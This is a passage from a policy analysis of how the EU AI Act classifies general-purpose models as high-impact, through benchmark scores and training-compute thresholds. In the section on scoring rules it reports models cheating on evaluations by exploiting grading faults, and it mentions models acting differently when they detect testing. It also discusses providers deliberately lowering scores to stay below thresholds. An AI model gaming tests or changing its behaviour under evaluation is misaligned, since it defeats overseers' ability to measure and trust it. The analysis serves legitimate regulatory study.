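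ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies, while OpenAI put the higher one in its launch announcement. Suppose Astra were the reference model and a new model scored 70% in the standard harness. The new model would be well above Astra's lower figure but about 30 points below its higher one. Since Article 3(64) refers to the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, a provider could argue for whichever recorded score suited it.

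Smaller differences are common. In Vals AI's tests of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a minimal harness that only let it type commands. It scored 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 76.2% in a third harness. These results ranked 19th, 37th and 41st on one list. A company's own software is therefore not always the best way to show what its model can do.

GPT-4o won medals in 4.6%, 12.1% or 18.6% of the competitions in MLE-Bench lite, depending on which of three harnesses Chan and colleagues used. The Joint Research Centre study used GPT-4o as the reference model in its worked example. If that example had included MLE-Bench lite, the choice of harness could have made the threshold for this benchmark four times as high. The top entry on the current leaderboard combines four models from three companies, so the leaderboard doesn't rank individual models.

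The best available reply is to test every model in the same harness. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose this, with a harness that roughly keeps pace with common practice. Whenever the regulator changed the harness, it would also have to retest the reference model. Epoch AI did something similar in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly. It then retested key models and removed the old results from its main chart.

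A common harness makes the comparison fair, but it may understate what a model can do in the product that people buy. The AI Office could also ask for a result from the provider's own best harness. If that result was much higher, officials would have reason to look more closely before letting the model stay outside the category.

Companies may report scores on the same benchmark using different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks did not run properly on their systems. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved 358 of them. If it failed the 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full set would be 71.6%.

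### Scoring rules, and what a pass proves

Even a mathematics test with one right answer per question needs scoring rules. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes three ways to mark the same answers. The first compares the text, the second treats 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and the third has another language model judge whether the answer is right. None of them gives points for a correct answer that lacks the required label. This could considerably lower the score of a capable model that is bad at following formatting instructions.

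Cheating has a much larger effect. In June 2026, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (measured in human working time) ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The higher estimate is about 25 times the lower one, or between four and five doublings. By Epoch's rough conversion of five index points per doubling, the gap would be about 23 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

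A model's benchmark score can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model tries 80 tasks, solves 40 honestly and passes another 16 by exploiting a fault in the grading program. Its success rate is 70% if the cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if testers discard those attempts. Using the same rule for every model would not solve the problem, because some models cheat more than others. If the reference model cheated often and the new model never did, the choice of rule could decide whether the new model had legal duties.

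Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible rule for a test of high-impact capabilities, since a model that cheats has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. The regulator would need to announce the rule in advance and pay people to read the attempts. A model that is unusually good at deceiving a grader may still deserve attention under Article 51(1)(b).

A test can also pass work that developers would not use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four people who maintain software projects reviewed solutions that the automatic grader had marked as correct. They would have rejected many of them. The reviewers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and a maintainer may reject working code for reasons such as style. But together with OpenAI's audit, the result shows that the grader can reject good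 solutions as well as accept bad ones.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about a hundred studies. They question whether many benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. They also object that benchmarks mostly test text models once and in isolation, while people use AI systems over time and with other tools. Commercial competition, they add, encourages companies to chase record scores. Three of the review's authors later edited the Joint Research Centre study, so the centre's staff knew these objections well.

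Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that rankings of models tend to stay much the same from one benchmark to another, even when the individual scores mean little. This is a good point, because Article 3(64) only requires comparing a model with others, not measuring how well it would do a real job. However, the study they cite compared programs that classify images, and the MMLU-Pro results suggest that rankings of language models can become unreliable once a benchmark is too easy. The review's criticism would be much more serious if a regulator used the same scores to decide that a model was safe.

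### When a low score pays

High scores help sell models, but a legal threshold gives a company whose model scores just above it a reason to want a lower score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get one. The company could deliberately make its model worse, either in general or on the benchmark that would lower the total score most. It could also leave the model unchanged and test it badly.

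Under their formula, the obvious target would be GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight. A model with a total of 1.09 would fall below the threshold of 0.99 if it got seven more of the benchmark's 198 questions wrong.

The first protection they suggest is reputation, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This should work well for a company that wants to be seen as the leader, but such a company will be far above the threshold anyway. It will work less well for a mid-ranked company whose customers care more about price. A company could also submit a poor result from the official harness and advertise a better one from its own. The regulator could prevent that by requiring providers to submit every score they have published or used internally for that benchmark.

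The second protection is a ban on training with the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. The researchers think that statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal a breach. The ban is worth having, but a company could weaken its model without using the questions, for example by removing scientific papers from the training data. If the model really became worse at science, the low score would be accurate and there would be little to object to. The danger is that a company could restore the ability after the test, so officials should test the version that customers use and test it again after major updates.

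The third is a detailed test procedure, which leaves little room for manipulation in multiple-choice tests. The researchers accept that it protects less well in agentic tests, where a slightly worse tool or a shorter time limit can lower the score without looking suspicious.

The last of the proposed protections is the strongest. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods that the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result counts. A provider would then gain little from a false report, and Article 101 of the Act already allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. But the wording limits the regulator to the provider's stated methods, so it would not catch a provider that openly used a poor one. The rule should allow the regulator to use any reasonable method that it also applies to the reference model.

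None of these measures deals with the possibility that a model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

### Who should run the tests

Providers can test their own models most cheaply and know best how to get good results from them, but they have the conflict of interest just described. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessments are more independent, use a wider range of methods and have more public credibility than a company's checks of itself often can.

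Outside testers can also run short of time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but only at the second-highest effort setting, because the testing period before release was too short to test the highest as well. On the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the highest setting raised Opus 5's score from 88.3% to 90.4%. A record score from rushed outside testing may therefore be slightly too low.

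How far a benchmark score can be trusted also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. That is enough to run most benchmarks, but often not enough to discover whether a provider has hidden an ability, because the most direct check is to train the model a little further and see whether the ability returns. In its comments on draft procedural rules that the Commission published in March 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that the level of access affects both the rigour of an evaluation and how much confidence others can have in it.

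Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand such access. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can use this power to check compliance when the information it has requested from a provider is insufficient, so the power is better suited to suspicious or disputed cases than to routine testing of every new model.

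The Commission has been preparing for outside evaluators since at least the spring of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed one another's work at a workshop to prepare for rules on conducting evaluations. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts broadly welcomed it but asked for clearer criteria, particularly on financial and management independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, an evaluator should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office has said that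 its views may still change.

In November 2026 the Office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as evaluations in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office has asked experts how long the evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and when a company may delay or black out parts of a report.

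Both projects concern models already in the systemic-risk category. A provider that reports a score just below the threshold would have no duty to admit an outside evaluator, even though its score most needs checking. Embedded evaluators could help indirectly if they work at a company that also has models outside the category, because they might notice that its internal scores for those models are higher than the ones it submitted.

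The most practical way to classify models would be for providers to test all their models and for the AI Office to repeat the tests on those near the threshold. This need not be expensive. At Hobbhahn and colleagues' suggested limits of $1,000 and three working days per benchmark, running all six benchmarks on ten models would cost $60,000 and take 180 working days, or 90 each for two people.

### Clear gaps and close calls

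Scores are good evidence when the difference between two models is much larger than the choice of test could produce. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 an index score of 156.2 (range 153.7 to 163.8) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 146.9 (range 144.2 to 152.6). The ranges do not overlap, and the scores differ by about eight months of progress. If GPT-5.4 were the reference model, a regulator could safely conclude that Sonnet 4.5 does not match it.

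Claude Opus 4.1's range (141.7 to 150.5) overlaps heavily with Sonnet 4.5's, so the two models are too close to rank, as are o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranges also probably don't cover every source of error, such as leaked tasks or a provider deliberately trying to score badly.

The score gap needed to support a legal decision depends on the benchmark. On the minimal-harness list for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 82.6% to 76.4%. That gap is too small because it disappears if GPT-5.5 runs in Codex. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5 by 28 points on the same list, more than four times that harness effect. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness moved Astra's score by 37 points, so even a 28-point lead might not be enough unless both models used the same harness.

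A regulator could allow for variation in scores by publishing a band around the threshold, with a width based on repeated tests in different harnesses. Models above the band would count as having high-impact capabilities, and models below it would not. For a model inside the band, the AI Office would run its own tests and consider other evidence, including training compute.

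## Does the training-compute presumption keep up with the frontier?

The presumption in Article 51(2) relies on compute because a provider can calculate it before there is a model to test. Negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Companies' largest training runs have since grown many times bigger, so the presumption now covers models far behind the frontier. Companies have also learned to get more capability out of each operation, so some capable models stay below the threshold.

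### Why lawmakers chose compute

Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a language model and how well it predicts the next piece of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre, reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with better predictions. But according to the study, compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. Compute therefore falls some way short of the "strong predictors" called for in recital 111.

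Compute has practical advantages that partly make up for this. Heim and Koessler (2024), whose paper is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it is easy to calculate and hard to evade, since a company that cuts compute will usually get a worse model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small companies. They recommend compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but consider it too crude to decide which safety measures a model needs. They think the Act mostly follows this advice, although a provider whose model exceeds the threshold takes on all of the Article 55 duties at once, unless it rebuts the presumption.

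Another advantage they list is that outsiders can check the figure, because cloud companies know how much computing their customers use. This is difficult in Europe because about 75% of data centres are outside the continent, as Erben and colleagues note, and it is unclear whether the Act gives officials the power to demand this data from cloud companies.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects that thresholds based only on compute move the Act away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works. The objection has some merit, since two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of the line if one company trained more efficiently. But any replacement would also have to be measurable before training, which rules out benchmark scores.

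### What providers have to count

The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to include and exclude.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the model |
| Generating training data that stays private, including samples the company throws away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
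| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model from whose outputs the new one learns |
| Any other computation that directly changes the parameters | Failed experiments from which only the staff learned something |

The rule on private training data matters because generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count limited to the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the total. (AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language models now also learn from their own attempts at problems.)

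The exemption for public data is harder to defend. The European Commission reasons that providers may be unable to tell synthetic data from other material on the internet. But a company that generated the data itself knows it is synthetic, and under the guidelines' wording it could put the data online and not count the compute used to generate it.

Providers can estimate the total in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. If the run lasted 90 days at 35% of peak speed, which are assumptions within the usual range, the calculation is:

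25,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The leading model of 2023 was therefore probably about twice the size of the threshold that negotiators chose that December.

The architecture method counts operations from the model's design. For a standard language model, the estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, the formula used earlier for ESM3.

For 23 models with enough published detail, these two methods gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both results and take their geometric mean. The European Commission lets providers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25. This imprecision affects few models, since training runs differ from one another by factors of ten or more,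 but a company close to the threshold has some freedom to choose which side it falls on.

### Models that another company has modified

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

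Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider, but one that adds 0.8 × 10^25 does not. The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same extra data takes more operations in a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore apply to smaller changes in large models than in small ones.

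If a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, it has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For one of the largest models, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this figure can add up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before it becomes a provider. A company that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it has a limit about 50 times lower, only because the original developer kept the figure secret.

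A modification can also substantially change a model's capabilities while using less than one third of the compute used to train the original. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues. This training greatly improved the model's reasoning but used only a quarter as much compute as pre-training, so another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's model would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

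The rule also leaves a gap for models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the second company does not count as a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company did not carry out the modification, so on the guidelines' wording neither has to notify the Commission. The one-third criterion is only indicative, however, and the Commission could depart from it.

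### The largest runs have left the threshold behind

The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. Companies bought more chips, the chips became faster, and training runs became longer. The 25,000 chips that GPT-4 reportedly used would take about six weeks to perform 10^25 operations at 35% of peak speed. xAI's cluster in Memphis, which reached 100,000 newer H100 chips in July 2024, could do the same work in a little over three days.

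Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 50 times the threshold. Training compute takes about 2.4 years to grow 50-fold if it grows fivefold a year (log 50 / log 5), and about 2.8 years if it grows fourfold. A new model that only just crossed the threshold when Grok 4 came out therefore used about as much training compute as a leading model from around the end of 2022 or the start of 2023.

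If the largest training runs have kept growing at the same pace, they would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, or 300 times the threshold. Growth may have slowed, because companies have a commercial reason to keep models small: a larger model costs more every time someone uses it. Even with no growth since Grok 4, the largest run would still be 50 times the threshold.

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a 50-fold difference in compute means a less than 50-fold difference in capability. But a 50-fold compute gap is still a wide margin for a definition that covers only models matching or exceeding the most advanced ones.

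### Efficient models below the line

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is much better than one trained with the same amount in 2023, because developers have improved their data, model designs and training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). This is equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3).

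If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would then take about 3.7 × 10^23. The figure would be 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end of the range and only about 7 × 10^22 at the fast end, which is below even the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. Estimates vary this much partly because testing training methods at full scale would be too expensive. The estimates also leave out some gains made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

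Greater training efficiency does not by itself mean that the Commission should lower the threshold, because Article 3(64) sets a relative standard of capability and the leading companies use efficient methods too. Under a fixed standard, the Commission should lower it. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold. The frontier then advances each year as if compute had grown fifteenfold, while a model held at 10^25 FLOP gains only the threefold improvement. A developer restricted to 10^25 FLOP would need about 3.6 years of such gains to equal a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and by then the best models would be far ahead again.

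Efficiency gains that all developers share are therefore no reason to expect frontier models to fall below the compute threshold. The presumption misses a frontier model when its developer is much more efficient than the others, or when the model's capabilities come from a source that the compute count does not include.

### Two models on the wrong side

Both kinds of error appear among the models that Hobbhahn and colleagues scored for the Joint Research Centre. Their reference model, GPT-4o, scored 0.99. The table compares three other models from 2024 whose developers published enough information to calculate their training compute.

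| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Score | Above 10^25? | Reaches 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |

For Llama, the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 4.06 × 10^25, from a more detailed calculation. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If its provider wrongly used the total, the estimate would be 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The Commission offers the simple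 formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Meta used more than 11 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, yet Llama 3.1 scored lower on these tests. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later. If general progress reduces the compute needed for a given score by a factor of three each year, it would explain a factor of about 1.6 over that period. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the two companies' methods and data, or from the tests.

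Qwen's lead over GPT-4o amounts to about seven questions on GPQA-diamond, which is too small to rely on given the known faults in these test results. Llama would have needed about 14 more percentage points on that benchmark to match GPT-4o, a gap that a badly configured test could perhaps explain. DeepSeek-V3's result is the most secure of the three, because it would have had to lose more than 25 points to fall below GPT-4o.

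A provider in Meta's position can try to correct the error by rebutting the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but one in DeepSeek's position does not have to notify, so the Commission may not learn about the model until it is public.

### Distillation and compute at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable parent model. DeepSeek did this with V3, which learned some of its reasoning from an R1 model. The new model can acquire much of the parent's ability with a small fraction of the compute, and the European Commission does not require its provider to count the compute used to train the parent.

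Suppose a company trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent model with 500 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, which the company keeps private. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating these tokens adds about 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold of 10^25, even if the parent took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

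If the company instead discarded nine of every ten samples that the parent model generated, it has to count the compute for all 10 trillion generated tokens. That is 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student model over the threshold. A company can therefore take on legal duties because it filtered its data more carefully.

Erben and colleagues defend leaving out the parent model's training compute, because nobody can reliably work out how much the parent's training contributes to the student. That is a good reason not to add the two totals together. But the student is just as capable either way, so the compute count is least informative for models whose abilities come mostly from another model.

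The guidelines are also unclear about companies that distil their own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. On a broad reading, a small model that a company distils from its flagship would count as the same model and share its legal status. But under the annex, providers count compute for a distilled model as if it were a separate model, even when the original is their own.

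The training-compute total excludes compute used to answer users, even if each answer needs a great deal of it, because Recital 111 covers only activities before deployment. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they usually do better when they can work for longer. A company can therefore improve results after release without further training. Benchmarks do capture this improvement if testers use a high effort setting.

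Training models to reason has also increased the share of compute used after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, because later training usually added only about 1% and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Within months, R1's later training had exceeded that range. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting all computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Heim and the other co-authors write that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift.

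Counting all of R1's training compute, including V3's, would still not have brought it into the category. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP made up 80% of the total, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing the same base models and improved them with later training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in the growth data up to 2024. If it did happen, a lower threshold would not help, because it would cover many weak models and still not distinguish the best ones.

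### How many models are above the line

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, and two had used more than 10^26, according to estimates in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Their forecast for the end of 2028, with 90% intervals, is:

| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
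| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

If the category covered 165 models, it would be hard to see it as one for the most advanced. The number under the Act could be quite different, though, and Kumar and Manning warn against reading their estimates as a count of regulated models. For example, some models never reach the EU market, and the Commission treats successive versions from one pre-training run as a single model.

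The Joint Research Centre study gives another forecast for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across its intervals, the lowest bound is 25 models and the highest is 2,007. That range is too wide to help much in deciding how many staff the AI Office needs, but both forecasts point to a growing workload.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and argue that 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A threshold of 10^26 does not fit that aim very well, because any fixed threshold can give the right count for a short time at most. It would have covered only two publicly available models in April 2025, and would cover about 81 by the end of 2028 on Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

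### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also studied what they call frontier-connected thresholds, which are set relative to the largest training run so far. A rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute would include a median of 14 to 16 models in the coming years, with a 90% range from 6 to 35. The count stays roughly stable because the threshold rises as the runs grow.

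With Grok 4 as the largest run, this rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen below it. The rule is much closer to the Act's definition than a fixed number is, because it compares a model with the current leaders. A provider could still apply it before training.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run has several weaknesses, most of which Erben and colleagues identify. Developers would find it harder to plan, because a rival's training run could change their status. The leading companies rarely publish their compute, so officials would have to rely on estimates or confidential notifications. A company might also announce an enormous run to raise the threshold for all other models, including its own. If it claimed 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, roughly the compute used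 to train Grok 4.

Basing the threshold on the trend across several companies would remove most of the influence of any one training run. For example, the Commission could set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 for July 2025 and double it every six months, to match fourfold annual growth. It would have reached 2 × 10^26 by July 2026. Providers would know the figure for any future date, and officials could correct the schedule if growth slowed.

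No version of this rule would catch a model like DeepSeek-V3, and raising the threshold at all would exclude some models that are more capable than their compute suggests. Erben and colleagues accept this, and would rather deal with efficient models through designation than lower the threshold for everyone. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations. The Commission could combine the two proposals by raising the threshold and asking providers of models between the old and new thresholds to run a few inexpensive benchmarks. It would have to extend that request down to models trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to catch another model like DeepSeek-V3.

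### Has the Commission changed the threshold?

No delegated act had changed the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, but that text would not include a draft that the Commission had not yet adopted or an act that Parliament and the Council were still examining.

The European Commission's published documents give no date for changing the compute threshold. The Commission wrote in its July 2025 guidelines that it would use delegated acts to further specify the tools and methods for evaluating high-impact capabilities. That statement concerns benchmarks and indicators under Article 51(1)(a), and the guidelines propose no new compute figure. When the Joint Research Centre (2025) released its six studies that October, it said it expected them to inform further policy and regulatory work, but it did not announce that the Commission would adopt the recommended threshold of 10^26.

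Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. If that means the most advanced models, a figure at least 50 times below the largest training run is hard to reconcile with this duty. The Commission could answer that the presumption is rebuttable, so a low threshold only makes some providers notify it and argue their case, while a high one might miss dangerous models. That answer supports caution about how far to raise the figure more than it supports leaving it where it was in 2023.

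Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an amendment. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 in that time, so a new fixed threshold would be somewhat out of date when it took effect. The Commission could avoid this by adopting a schedule of rising thresholds in one act. Article 51(3) lets it "amend" the thresholds but does not say whether that includes replacing a number with a formula, so a list of dates and figures would be safer.

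## Should a model leave the category once better models exist?

Any threshold that rises with the most advanced models will eventually be higher than some models that once exceeded it, and the AI Act has no explicit rule for those models. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, and the present tense suggests that a model leaves the category once it no longer matches the most advanced models. The European Commission sets a date for the comparison in its guidelines but does not address what happens to a model's status afterwards.

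### How fast a leader falls behind

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. At that pace, a model that has the top score at release falls outside a 5-point margin after four months and a 10-point margin after eight.

GPT-5 closely followed this schedule. It led with 150 points in August 2025, but in December it was just over 5 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. In April 2026 it was almost 12 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September it was 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

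A strong model that doesn't lead at release stays in the category for less time. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, 3 points behind the leader, and fell outside the 5-point margin 17 days later. Its provider would have had to prepare for the Article 55 duties even though the model would have been in the category for less than three weeks.

The table shows how many developers had at least one model that would have qualified under each of three rules. The counts use model scores published by Epoch AI. The last row adds only Astra to the models released by mid-August.

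| Date | Best score | Within 5 points | Within 10 points | Fixed line at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 13 August 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 September 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Under the 10-point rule, Astra's release would have removed Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI from the category at once. Google and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, would each have stayed in by less than half a point.

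### The case for letting models leave

The argument for letting models leave the category has three premises: new dangers appear first in the leading models, regulators can examine only a few models closely, and a fixed threshold covers more developers every year.

There is good evidence that new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, at least in hacking. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. In July, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3 and other models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

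Expert attention is scarce too. For its July comparison, AISI tested only two open-weight models, chosen because they seemed likely to be the best at hacking. But providers do most of the work under Article 55, and a company that has already assessed a model needs less work to keep the assessment current. Scarce expert attention is therefore a weaker reason to end providers' duties than to have officials review older models less often.

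The table supports the premise about fixed lines. A line at GPT-5's level would have covered one developer at first and ten a year later, and it would eventually cover almost every serious developer. The number of developers within 10 points of the leader has risen and fallen between four and eight.

Even if all three premises are true, it may not be safe to release an overtaken model from its duties. That also depends on whether the model becomes less dangerous once better ones exist. One reason to think it does is that defenders have had time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

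Another, less convincing reason for a model to leave the category is that an attacker who can use the best model gains little from an older one. Developers usually guard their best models. The public versions of the leading American models in the joint test have safeguards that the testers had to switch off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore get more help from a model several months behind.

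### The case against

Hacker and colleagues object that a relative definition creates a "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because a rival has released a better one, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. For example, a model that could help someone attack a power grid could still do so after a competitor releases a more advanced model.

They support this with cases in which older or less advanced AI has caused serious harm, including the use of image models to make sexualised pictures of people without their consent and the recurring failure of outdated AI in banks. The image case is relevant because some image generators are general-purpose models under the Commission's rule of thumb. The banking case is weaker because software built for one banking task is not a general-purpose model, so Article 55 would not cover it under any definition of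 high-impact capabilities.

The danger may even grow after better models come out, because the same ability becomes cheaper. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. At the lower price, more people can afford to try an attack, and one person can try many more times.

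Hacker and colleagues also object that during a plateau, when the best models stop improving, it becomes "entirely fuzzy" which models count as the most advanced. Epoch's data show no lasting plateau since September 2024, but the best score rose only from 161.7 to 162.5 between 23 April and mid-August 2026. By then the top four models were within 1.5 points of one another, and each had an uncertainty range more than 5 points wide, so nobody could tell from the scores which was best.

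A margin solves most of that problem, since all four models would qualify whatever their order. But weaker developers keep improving during a plateau, so the category grows. In those sixteen weeks, the number of developers within 10 points of the leader rose from five to eight. If a plateau lasted for years, a relative definition would have much the same problem as a fixed line, because it would cover more and more developers.

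### When is a risk "specific to" the best models?

The wording of Article 3(65) also affects whether models should leave the category, because a systemic risk has to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read that phrase.

If the law is read by type of risk, a risk would count as systemic only if its type arises in the most advanced models and not in others. Help with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism would probably all fail this test, because older models can contribute to them to some extent. Very few risks would then count as systemic.

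Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. On one reading, a risk would be specific to the best models if its level were significantly higher for them than for less advanced ones. Recital 110 supports this reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with capability.

Under a test based on the presence of a capability, a risk would qualify if the best models have the capability behind it, even if weaker models have it too. Writing text would count as such a capability, so large-scale discrimination and false output could be systemic risks.

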